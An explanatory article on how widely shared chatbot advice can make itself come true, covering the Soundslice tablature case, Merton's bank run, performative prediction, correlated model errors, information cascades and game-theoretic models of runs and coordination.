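# Self-Fulfilling AI Advice: How Widely Shared Recommendations Coordinate the People Who Follow Them

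## What it means for advice to make itself come true

Self-fulfilling AI advice is advice from an AI model that comes true, wholly or partly, because people follow it. Economists and sociologists have studied the same effect in human forecasters since the 1920s, and the standard example is a rumor of insolvency that ruins a sound bank. AI models extend the effect's reach because large numbers of people now ask a handful of chatbots similar questions. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026), a theoretical study of populations guided by language models, argues that the behavior of these people is then no longer just the sum of independent decisions. If the outcome matches the answer they all got, the model looks accurate, even if it based that answer on no knowledge of the world.

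In 2025, a false claim by ChatGPT about the website Soundslice came true because people acted on it. Soundslice turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play back and edit. Its error logs began to fill with screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music in plain text. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025), one of the site's developers, describes being puzzled for weeks before finding that ChatGPT was telling people to import their tablature into Soundslice to hear it played. Soundslice had never had that feature, but new users kept arriving expecting it, so the company considered adding disclaimers and then decided to build an importer instead. Soundslice's help page now explains how to use it. An evaluator would have marked ChatGPT's answer wrong before the importer existed,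 but would mark the same answer right today.

### Forecasts, signals and coordination points

The *fundamental* is the value or outcome that would hold if nobody acted on the advice. For Soundslice, the fundamental was a website with no tablature importer. A *self-fulfilling forecast* comes true partly because people acted on it, and a *self-defeating forecast* becomes less true because of how people react to it. Advice counts as a forecast if following it makes sense only when some claim is true. "Buy this share" implies that the price will rise, and "import your tab at Soundslice" implied that the site would accept it.

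A *public signal* is information that many people see and know that others see. Knowing that others see it matters a great deal when the right choice depends on what everyone else is about to do. It made no difference at Soundslice, where each user just wanted to hear a guitar part. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would wait in New York City for someone they couldn't contact. According to the American Economic Association, many chose noon under the clock in Grand Central Station. In another exercise, people had only a map, and seven out of eight managed to meet at the bridge. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, and concluded in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that "any key that is mutually recognized as the key becomes the key."

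A *coordination point* is an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. A chatbot's answer can serve as one. If two strangers each know that the other will ask the same chatbot where to meet, both can go to the place it suggests, even if that place has no other advantage.

Shared information can also steer recipients away from the option it describes. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents, all running on one GPT model, choose every day between two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of drivers on that road, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. When the agents received a daily tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, they averaged 64 minutes. When the tip also warned that many drivers would probably see it and switch to that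 road, about 96% of the agents took the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. At a split of 47 to 3, a driver on the crowded road could have cut the trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, but hardly any did. The forecast of congestion kept the recommended road nearly empty. Groups of 20 people who got the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split, so the effect of a forecast depends heavily on who receives it.

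### Morgenstern's objection and Merton's bank

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a co-founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasts were bound to fail because people react to them. He had spent time at Harvard, whose Economic Service was trying to predict the business cycle from regular patterns in a set of curves. He thought an economy was too complex for such patterns, but *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014) recounts a deeper objection, that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure." Morgenstern compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty. Holmes picks a destination, Moriarty anticipates it, Holmes anticipates that, and so on without end. The problem would be worse in an economy, where far more than two people are guessing about each other.

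People react to forecasts, as Morgenstern argued, but their reactions can push the outcome toward the forecast, not only away from it as he assumed. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), tells a parable set in 1932 about the Last National Bank, which is solvent and doing well when a rumor spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors line up to withdraw their savings, the lines alarm other depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. Withdrawing is sensible for each depositor once enough others are doing it. Economists call this *strategic complementarity*, meaning that each person gains more from an action the more others take it.

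Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that evokes new behavior, which then makes the belief true. Predictions of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. Merton added that the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right from the start, so the error survives because the record seems to support it. In a footnote, he mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy" that prevents its own fulfillment, but does not develop the idea.

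### Why some forecast can survive publication

By the 1950s, there were good examples of both self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts. It remained unclear whether a forecaster who knew how people would react to a forecast could account for that reaction and still be right. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, concluded that this was possible. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions, which can change events, from private ones, which the forecaster shares with no one and which therefore change nothing.

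Write ŷ for the published forecast and y for the outcome, both as shares between 0 and 1. A response function R gives the outcome that each forecast leads to:

y = R(ŷ)

A published forecast ŷ comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ, which means that the gap between outcome and forecast, g(ŷ) = R(ŷ) − ŷ, is zero. When the forecast is 0, the gap cannot be negative, because no outcome lies below 0. When the forecast is 1, the gap cannot be positive, because no outcome lies above 1. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, then g is continuous too and must equal zero for some forecast from 0 to 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, present the same proof as a drawing exercise: a pencil line from the left edge of a square to the right edge must touch the diagonal if the pencil stays inside the square and on the paper.

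This refutes Morgenstern's claim of impossibility, at least for continuous responses, but it does not show that a forecast that comes true after publication is self-fulfilling. The theorem also applies to the comet, where R is flat because the outcome is the same whatever astronomers publish. Only the forecast that equals the fundamental comes true. If R slopes downward, as with drivers who avoid a road when they hear it will be busy, exactly one forecast again comes true.

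Suppose that during a bank run, a forecast that a share ŷ of depositors will withdraw leads a share R(ŷ) = 3ŷ² − 2ŷ³ to do so. This S-shaped curve is chosen for illustration. A forecast of 10% leads about 3% to withdraw, and a forecast of 90% leads about 97% to withdraw. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% all come exactly true. A forecaster can therefore publish either "nobody will withdraw" or "everybody will" and expect a perfect score without examining the bank's finances.

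The proof depends on continuity. Suppose all drivers take the main road if the forecast puts less than half of the traffic there, and all avoid it otherwise. R then jumps from 1 to 0 at the halfway mark, and no single forecast comes true. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) also found, using a general model of exchange under uncertainty, that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data.

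A more recent paper, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), handles the jumps by letting the forecaster randomize and requiring only that forecasts match outcomes on average, including within groups of cases picked out by a chosen set of tests. Such forecasts always exist for outcomes in a bounded range, however abruptly people respond, and there are efficient methods for finding them. On the road with the jump, the forecaster could toss a coin each morning between 49% and 51%. Everyone takes the road on about half the days and nobody on the rest, so forecasts and outcomes both average about 50%, but a driver would learn nothing useful from the forecasts. Perdomo proves more generally that predictions can pass very demanding tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Perdomo's field, *performative prediction*, is the machine-learning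 study of predictions that change what they predict. The investor George Soros has written about a similar circularity in markets under the name "reflexivity."

### Four conditions for the loop

For an AI model to gain a reputation for accuracy in this way, four things have to hold together.

1. **A shared answer.** Many people get the same advice, or advice close enough to push them in the same direction. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) quotes Gary Gensler, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, on the danger of herding in finance when separate actors receive "the same signal from a base model or data aggregator."
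2. **Enough followers.** How many that takes varies enormously. A steady stream of hopeful guitarists was enough to change the plans of one small company, while the share price of a large one takes far more money to move. *Who Is Really Playing?* models users as following their AI system's advice faithfully, and defends this as a strong but well-grounded approximation. The loop can run on much less.
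3. **An outcome that moves toward the advice.** Deposits in a shaky bank behave this way and traffic on a recommended road does not, however many drivers listen.
4. **Grading on that outcome.** Somebody has to compare the advice with what happened and credit the adviser with the match. Without this step people may still ruin a bank, but nobody comes away trusting the rumor-monger more.

A predictor can do well under such grading with little information about the people whose choices it predicts. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could take two boxes or only the second. The first box held a guaranteed dollar, and the contents of the second depended on an AI system's earlier prediction of their choice. For one group of 101 people, the prediction was always that they would take both. Over five rounds, fewer and fewer of them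 took only the second box, so the system's hit rate rose even though its prediction never changed. These participants did not see the prediction before choosing, so they were not following advice.

### Would the opposite advice also have come true?

A well-informed forecast and a self-fulfilling one can have identical track records. The forecast was self-fulfilling if the opposite advice, followed just as widely, would also have come true.

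The question is adapted from a test by the sociologist Michael Biggs. Merton required that the belief be false at the outset, but Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, points out that sometimes there is no earlier fact for it to contradict. If police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it is hard to say whether the crowd was "really" peaceable beforehand, but one can still ask whether it would have dispersed had the police held back. Biggs therefore includes *arbitrary* beliefs as well as false ones, meaning beliefs where a different belief would have created a different reality. Many questions that people ask chatbots have answers of this sort, such as which bar will be lively on Friday.

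If ChatGPT's answer had been that Soundslice could not import ASCII tablature, that answer would very probably have stayed true as well. The guitarists would have stayed away, and Holovaty had such an importer near the bottom of the list of software to write that year. Merton mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination, where there was something close to a real trial of the opposite belief. White unionists kept Black workers out on the ground that they were strikebreakers, and exclusion left many of those workers few ways to get a job except by breaking strikes. Merton reports that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where unions did admit Black workers.

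Information can be accurate and spread quickly without making itself come true. Suppose a chatbot tells thousands of visitors that a museum closes at five, and they all arrive in time. If it had said eight instead, the museum would still have closed at five, and late arrivals would have found the doors locked. The wrong answer could have come true if so many people came that the museum extended its hours, which is roughly what happened at Soundslice.

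Many forecasts fall between purely self-fulfilling and purely informed. Suppose 20% of a town's diners would choose a certain restaurant without any advice, and each percentage point in a published forecast of its share adds half a point to its actual share. A forecast of 40% then comes exactly true. A forecast of 80% produces a share of 60%, so it misses by 20 points instead of the 60 it would have missed by if nobody had listened. In such cases, it is useful to ask how much of the match came from people acting on the forecast.

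When people imitate each other, the advice may have no effect. People who join a line because they see one would join it whatever a chatbot had told them. Imitation and self-fulfilling advice often mix, as in Merton's bank, where a rumor starts the run and seeing other depositors keeps it going. But a shared adviser can lead everyone to act at once, without any of them seeing what the others do.

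Explicit collusion is harder to separate from self-fulfilling advice. If sellers have privately agreed on a price and a pricing tool recommends the same one, the opposite recommendation would not have changed the price, because the agreement fixed it. But if the sellers have agreed to charge whatever the tool recommends, the opposite recommendation would also have come true, and only evidence of the agreement can show that they colluded. Open conventions pass this test too, since British drivers would keep right if everyone else did. Biggs excludes such cases because the drivers know why they keep left, whereas Merton's depositors believe they have merely found out the truth about their bank.

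## Why many users get the same answer

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice ask ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users by early December 2026, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief that cites Bloomberg. Its market share depends on what is counted. At the end of May, the analytics firm Sensor Tower gave ChatGPT 46.4% of monthly users, Google's Gemini 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude 10.3%, according to IT之家's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026). These shares are based on the sum of every app's monthly users, so someone who uses two assistants is counted twice. Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of website and app sessions across six chatbots in September, and that no rival reached 10%, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

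Sessions are probably the better guide here, because they come closer to counting questions. The chance that two of those sessions, picked at random, are both with ChatGPT is about 0.81², or 66%. The same calculation on Sensor Tower's figures gives only about a 30% chance that two users share an assistant. Two people using the same assistant may still get different models, since one service can run several.

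### How often one model repeats itself

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, draws one, and repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called *temperature* makes the draw more or less random. Two people who type the same question can therefore get different answers, but models tend to give one answer much more often than the others. If a model answers A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time, two users get the same answer with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%.

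*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* reports agreement rates of this kind for 16 models and 301 people in the United States, using 12 open questions such as "name any city in the world." Each model answered each question 50 times under each set of instructions, each time in a fresh chat with no memory of the others. Some instructions asked only for a valid answer. Others promised a reward for matching the answer of another randomly chosen participant, and still others promised one for giving a different answer. The experiment paired people with people and models with models.

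| Average agreement rate | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| All pairs of models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Asking a chatbot for any valid answer is closest to ordinary use, where nobody tells it about its other users. When asked each question this way 50 times, Claude 4 Sonnet gave an average of 1.6 different answers, while 50 people gave about 19.

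When the models had a reason to match answers, they more often chose ones that stand out. They picked the number 1 about 6% of the time when choosing freely and 79% of the time when trying to match. A chatbot should therefore be good at giving a coordination point to users who ask where everyone else will go.

The models were much worse at avoiding each other's answers. In their written reasoning, they often concluded correctly that they should choose something obscure, but copies of one model still chose the same answer 27% of the time. They could think of alternatives. When they first had to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, the rate fell to 12%.

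These questions had no right answer, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The results show how strongly a model favors certain answers when nothing else determines the choice, which is also when a shared answer is most likely to be arbitrary.

### What makes answers differ

Raising the temperature to its maximum lowered agreement in all three conditions, but people were still better at giving different answers. When the plain question came with an instruction to think thoroughly, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45% among the 14 models still available for that test. When the experimenters had models answer as people with the age, gender, job, ethnicity and education of real participants, agreement moved closer to the human level but did not match it.

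Real users supply more context than that. They mention their budget or their children, and a chatbot with memory adds facts from earlier conversations to the prompt. This context should make answers vary most where the right answer depends on who is asking, as with what to cook or whether to refinance a mortgage. Whether a share price will rise does not depend on the user's age, so there is no good reason for that forecast to vary from one user to the next.

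### Similar mistakes across companies

Asking a competitor's model helps less than one might expect, because AI companies train on overlapping collections of text and tune their models in similar ways. As a result, the models have *correlated errors*, meaning they tend to be wrong together, and their mistakes do not cancel out.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models give the same wrong answer, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The leaderboard from the company HuggingFace had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60%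 of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

Models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added nearly 8 points on HuggingFace. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for those factors. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

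However, two students who had never met would also agree on wrong answers more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct and so attract the more accurate models. The leaderboards have no comparison group of people, so they show that models make similar mistakes, but not how much more similar than people's mistakes are.

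Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well resumes fit job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. This task bears on whether one applicant can fail every employer's screening. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. That may be somewhat too high, because any quirk in the human rating shows up as an error in every model.

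### How many independent opinions a crowd is worth

Averaging many opinions works well when their errors are independent, and correlation limits how far it can go. Suppose N people estimate the same quantity. Each estimate has variance σ², a measure of how widely it scatters, and any two estimates have correlation ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average adds up N individual variances and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, and divides by N²:

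Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As the crowd grows, (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks toward zero, while ρσ² stays where it is. The average of n independent opinions would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the effective number of independent opinions:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Averaging the estimates of N people whose errors have correlation ρ reduces random error as much as averaging n = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With ρ = 0.3, n is about 2.7 for ten people and 3.3 for a thousand. It is also about 3.3 for a million, because n can never exceed 1/ρ. The formula covers only random error. If everyone is too optimistic by the same amount, averaging does not reduce that bias, however low the correlation.

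Answers in a large crowd can have an average correlation of 0.3 when only 55% of people repeat the same chatbot's answer. Suppose a fraction *a* of the crowd repeats it, the rest judge independently, and all are equally accurate on average. Two people picked at random both repeat the chatbot with probability *a*², so the average correlation is about *a*², and 0.55² is about 0.3.

Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, applied the formula to daily Buy and Sell calls that Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. In calm markets, when all three made a call on the same stock, they all recommended buying it 97% of the time. The correlation between one model being right and another being right was 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.96), or 1.03, independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared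 with 64.9% for three independent voters of the same accuracy. The high correlation mostly reflects a shared tendency to recommend buying, since models that all say Buy are right or wrong together. The strength of that tendency varied, with Sells making up 1.8% of Claude's calls, 8.5% of Gemini's and 27.5% of DeepSeek's. The data cover mostly technology stocks over nine months, and other kinds of questions may well produce more disagreement.

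*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites two findings. In a prediction market, ten AI forecasters tuned to human preferences were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.7 among the ten. Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models acted more alike in a simulated market.

### Mistaking repetition for confirmation

Someone who sees a thousand people make the same choice may mistake three or four pieces of evidence for a thousand. A similar problem already occurs in AI evaluation, where developers often use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that each grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

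Economists model how such misreadings build up as *information cascades*. People take turns choosing between A and B, one of which is better, with no reason at the start to favor either. Each person has a private hint that is right 70% of the time and sees what earlier people chose, but not their hints. If the first two choose A, a third person whose hint favors B should still choose A, since two hints outweigh one. Everyone later faces the same situation, so the whole line chooses A because of the first two hints.

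With a shared AI signal, each person has a 50% chance of having asked the same chatbot instead of having a hint of their own. The chatbot gives everyone the same answer, which is also right 70% of the time, and nobody can see who asked it. Suppose the first two people both choose A. If their hints were certainly independent, A would be 5.4 times as likely as B to be the better option. With a 50% chance that each of them asked the chatbot, the ratio is 3.8. If both had certainly asked it, the ratio would be 2.3, the same as for a single hint.

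The difference can change what the next person ought to do. Suppose the third person in line has unusually good information, right 80% of the time, and it favors B by 4 to 1. If they treat the earlier choices as independent, those choices favor A by 5.4 to 1, which outweighs their own information, so they will choose A. If they allow for the chatbot's influence, the earlier choices favor A by only 3.8 to 1, so they will choose B. A shared adviser makes people choose alike, but knowing about it gives onlookers a reason to rely less on the crowd and more on their own information. The damage is greatest when many people use the same source and few suspect that others do.

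Better AI doesn't remove the problem. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time and everybody can work out what it answered, nobody whose own hint is right 70% of the time has reason to go against it. The crowd is then wrong 10% of the time, however large it is. If 1,000 people with independent 70% hints each voted by their own hint, the majority would almost never be wrong.

AI agents can settle on the same choice without any hints. ScienceAlert describes an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues in which each agent started with one of two meaningless options, saw what all the others had chosen, and chose again. Most models tended to adopt the more popular option. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached consensus in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested, while Llama 3 70B agents did so only in groups of up to about 30.

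### How many people follow the advice

The number of people who use an assistant limits how many could act on its advice, but users can ignore what it recommends. Recommendations are carried out automatically only when the software acts by itself. Robinhood, a brokerage for ordinary investors, reported more than 150,000 trading accounts run by AI agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. That is a tiny number compared with how many people use ChatGPT.

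For everyone else, the evidence is indirect. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* cites a field study in which access to generative AI made behavior in cryptocurrency markets more uniform, and another that used ChatGPT outages to test whether the chatbot facilitates trading. Effects like these suggest that some investors act on what they read. They don't show what share of investors follow the advice, because an outage also affects those who use ChatGPT to summarize the news and then decide for themselves. People who receive the same advice also don't always act alike, as the human drivers showed in the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues.

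However, even low compliance can matter. In a crowd of 1,000 where 10% repeat one model's answer and the rest judge independently, the crowd provides about as much information as 92 independent opinions. That number falls to about 16 when 25% repeat the answer, and to about 4 when 50% do.

The share of people who follow the same recommendation depends on more than a chatbot's popularity. Suppose that half the diners in a town ask a chatbot where to eat, 80% of those use the same one, 60% of those get its most common answer, and half of those follow it. These figures are invented, but none of them is extreme. Together they imply that 12% of the town's diners would go to one restaurant, which may be more than it can seat.

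## Why following the shared answer can be rational

It can make sense to follow a chatbot's advice even if you are certain that the chatbot knows nothing about the subject. Two conditions are enough: many other people will follow the advice, and the recommended action's advantage over the alternative grows with the share of people who take it. The second condition is called strategic complementarity, and it also drove the run on Merton's bank. It doesn't hold on a congested road, where a route's advantage shrinks as more drivers take it.

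### A fund run with two correct answers

Suppose the investors in a fund must decide today whether to withdraw their money. Withdrawing pays 1. Staying pays 1.5 if fewer than 60% withdraw, because the fund can then hold its investments until they mature. If 60% or more withdraw, the fund has to sell everything at a loss, and staying pays 0.

Now suppose 70% of the investors ask the same chatbot and do what it recommends, while the other 30% never look at their accounts, so they stay. The fund is so large that no single investor can change the outcome.

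| Chatbot's answer | Share withdrawing | A follower gets | A follower who did the opposite would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Withdraw" | 70% | 1 | 0 |
| "Stay" | 0% | 1.5 | 1 |

Following the advice is each follower's best reply, whether the chatbot says "withdraw" or "stay". "Withdraw" implies that the fund will fail and "stay" implies that it will survive, and whichever the chatbot says comes true. It could choose its advice for every fund by coin toss and still have a perfect record. But investors get 1.5 each after "stay" and an average of only 0.7 after "withdraw", because those who never looked at the advice lose everything.

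The same reasoning holds when 60% or more of the investors follow the advice. It fails at 50%. If the advice is to withdraw, half the investors leave, the fund survives, and the followers get 1 instead of the 1.5 they would have received by staying.

Followers don't need to be sure that enough others will follow. If p is the probability that at least 60% withdraw, staying pays 1.5(1 − p) on average, which is less than the 1 from withdrawing whenever p is above one third. An investor who hears "withdraw" should therefore withdraw if there is more than a one-in-three chance that enough others will too. An investor who hears "stay" needs to be at least two-thirds confident that the fund will hold, so with these payoffs the chatbot needs less credibility to start a run than to prevent one.

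### Correlated equilibrium and sunspots

Game theorists call this arrangement a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept due to the economist Robert Aumann. A device, possibly a random one, gives each player a recommendation, and no player can expect to gain by ignoring theirs while everyone else follows. A traffic light works this way, even though it has no information about which driver is in a hurry. The device can give different players different recommendations, but a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer just selects one of the outcomes that would be stable without it.

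Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, proved that if every player maximizes their expected payoff given what they know, and all of them start from the same probabilities before receiving any information, their choices form a correlated equilibrium. The short proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* uses the shared starting probabilities only at the end. Without them, the players still follow a correlated equilibrium, but each has their own view of how likely each recommendation is. So rationality does not protect a crowd from an ignorant adviser. The theorem also doesn't determine which of the many possible equilibria people will reach, or explain why they would listen to a chatbot rather than some other signal.

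Economists call this kind of signal a *sunspot*, meaning an event that has no bearing on the fundamentals but still changes the outcome because everyone sees it and expects others to react. The coin-tossing chatbot in the fund example is a sunspot. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) trace the idea to Costas Azariadis in 1981 and to David Cass and Karl Shell in 1983. The name comes from William Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who thought that actual sunspots did affect an agricultural economy.

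Real chatbots' answers, however, do contain information. Morris and Shin object to sunspot models, in which the shared signal is uninformative, because most public information both informs people about the world and serves as a focal point for their beliefs. Their own model includes both effects.

### Guessing what others will guess

The model builds on a comparison Keynes made in 1936 in *The general theory of employment, interest and money*. He argued that it is not sensible to pay 25 for an investment you think is worth 30 if you also believe the market will value it at 20 in three months. He compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition who must pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the entrant whose choice comes closest to the average preferences of all the entrants, so each picks the faces that are, in Keynes's words, "likeliest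 to catch the fancy of the other competitors." If a chatbot published its own top six, a sensible entrant would study that list even if the chatbot had poor taste, because the list could influence what the other entrants choose.

In Morris and Shin's version, each person chooses a number, for instance how much to pay for a share. They want to be close to its true value θ, and also close to what everyone else chooses. The coordination motive r, between 0 and 1, is the weight on being close to the others. The best choice for person i is

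aᵢ = (1 − r) × (i's estimate of θ) + r × (i's estimate of the average choice)

Each person receives a public signal y, which everyone sees, and a private signal xᵢ. Each signal equals the true value θ plus a random error. A signal's *precision* is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The public signal has precision α and the private signal has precision β. Someone who cared only about the true value would estimate it as (αy + βxᵢ)/(α + β), which weights each signal in proportion to its precision.

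To find out what people do when they also care about each other, suppose everyone puts weight k on their private signal and 1 − k on the public one. Private errors cancel out across a large population, so the average choice is kθ + (1 − k)y. Substituting this into the formula for the best choice gives a weight on the private signal of β(1 − r + rk)/(α + β). In equilibrium that must equal k, and solving for k leaves the public signal with a weight of

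α / (α + β(1 − r))

If the two signals are equally precise (α = β = 1), the weight on the public signal rises from 0.5 at r = 0 to 0.8 at r = 0.75. The public signal gets the extra weight because it helps predict other people's actions as well as the true value.

Suppose a share is worth 100 and a chatbot tells everyone it is worth 110. With no coordination motive, investors would pay 105 on average. With a coordination motive of r = 0.75, they would pay 108, so the chatbot's estimate is 2 above the going price and 10 above the true value. Nobody in this model is making a mistake, because any investor who relied less on the chatbot would expect to do worse.

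### Does the extra weight do harm?

In Morris and Shin's model, competition to be close to others' choices is zero-sum, so the group as a whole benefits only when choices are close to the true value. People rely too heavily on the public signal, which increases the harm from its errors, and a more precise public signal can leave the group worse off.

Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, showed how rarely this happens. Extra public precision does harm only if

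α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

The right-hand side is at most 1/8, which it reaches at r = 0.75. Harm therefore requires the public signal's error variance to be more than eight times the private signal's, and even then it occurs only for some values of r. Svensson also showed that having a public signal at least as precise as the private ones is always better than having none.

Suppose r = 0.75 and private signals have an error variance of 1. Without a chatbot, the average squared distance from the true value is 1. An equally precise chatbot lowers it to 0.68. Weighting the two signals equally would lower it to 0.5, so people lose part of the benefit but are still better off. A chatbot with an error variance of 8 raises the average from 1 to 1.33. Chatbots have access to far more published information than most of their users, so they should be precise enough to help on most questions.

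Morris, Shin and Tong, in a reply again titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted these conclusions but pointed out that the original model assumes independent errors. They gave an example in which a central bank has two sources, one of which shares an error with the public's private information. When the two sources are equally noisy, using both lowers the error variance of the bank's announcement from 1 to 0.5. But it also moves people's choices further from the truth, raising the average squared distance from 0.35 to about 0.39, because the announcement now repeats an error that people already have. A chatbot trained on the same articles that its users read could cause the same problem.

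They also worried that the more a central bank shapes what investors believe, the more it will see "merely its own reflection" when it looks to markets for clues about the economy. Similarly, a chatbot that searches for market commentary could find articles based on its own earlier answers.

### When small private differences leave one outcome

The fund example assumed that everyone knew exactly how many withdrawals the fund could survive. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that a little private uncertainty about such a number can leave only one possible outcome. Such models are called *global games*, and Morris and Shin applied them to currency crises in 1998.

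Let θ now be the share of withdrawals at which the fund fails. Each investor has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ, and this time nobody stays by default. Investors withdraw if their estimates are so low that they expect the fund to fail whatever others do. Those with slightly higher estimates realize that many others probably have estimates that low, so they withdraw too, and the same reasoning then applies to investors with still higher estimates. A similar chain of reasoning runs downward from investors who are sure that the fund would survive even if everybody left. The two chains meet at a single cutoff, below which investors withdraw and above which they stay.

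An investor whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff cannot tell whether most others have higher or lower estimates. To that investor, any share of withdrawals between 0 and 100% is then equally likely, so the fund survives with probability θ and staying pays 1.5θ on average. That equals the payoff from withdrawing, 1, when θ is two thirds. The fund in the example fails if 60% of investors withdraw, so its θ of 0.6 is below the cutoff. If the private errors are small, everyone withdraws, although they would all have been better off staying.

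This is a serious objection to the story of the ignorant adviser. With only one outcome left, a chatbot known to choose its advice by coin toss has no influence. If its advice is "stay", rational investors ignore it and the fund fails. If its advice is "withdraw", it will be right, but the fund would have failed anyway.

The objection weakens when the chatbot is well informed. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) cites a result by Christian Hellwig that several outcomes become possible again once public information is precise enough relative to private information. People then rely so heavily on the public signal that their private estimates no longer determine what others will do. Advice from a chatbot that knows a lot about a fund may therefore become self-fulfilling more easily than advice from one that everybody knows is guessing. Danielsson and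 Uthemann expect AI systems to push markets in this direction because the systems use similar data and designs.

People don't follow the theory closely in the laboratory. In experiments by Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Axel Ockenfels, participants with public information settled on a single cutoff for when to attack a currency, although theory allows many. They also attacked more readily than participants with private information did.

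### Algorithms that learn from past payoffs

Several researchers have replaced the investors in these models with AI. A common choice is *Q-learning*, a simple method in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each action pays. The program usually picks the action with the higher estimate but sometimes picks one at random, which it does less often as training goes on.

*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated a fund with 50 investors, of whom 20 always stayed and 30 were AI programs. Withdrawing paid 1. Staying paid up to 2θ, where θ is here the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1. Staying paid less as more investors withdrew, because the fund had to sell 1.25 of assets for every 1 it paid out. Whatever the others did, withdrawing was best below θ = 0.5 and staying was best above about 0.77. Between those values, both a full run and no run were equilibria.

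After 500,000 rounds of training, the Q-learning investors all withdrew when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. An investor who expects each of the others to withdraw with a 50% chance would use the same cutoff. The Q-learning investors avoided a run in most of the range where one was possible.

Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, reached a more alarming conclusion with two Q-learning speculators, each able to attack a currency at a cost of 18. For values of θ between 0 and 100, an attack succeeded only if both took part, and it then paid each of them θ − 18. Against an opponent that attacks at random half the time, attacking pays θ/2 − 18 on average, which is positive when θ is above 36. The programs switched from leaving the currency alone to attacking it together at about that value. Human players in a comparable experiment by Jeongbin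 Kim and Thomas Palfrey coordinated on the attack only about 12% of the time.

The two studies' findings are more similar than their conclusions suggest, because in both, the programs chose as if the others were tossing coins. Choosing this way produces a crisis in Yang's game for most values of θ because the players profit from attacking together, while in the fund they profit from staying. Whether such programs are dangerous therefore depends a good deal on who gains from the crisis.

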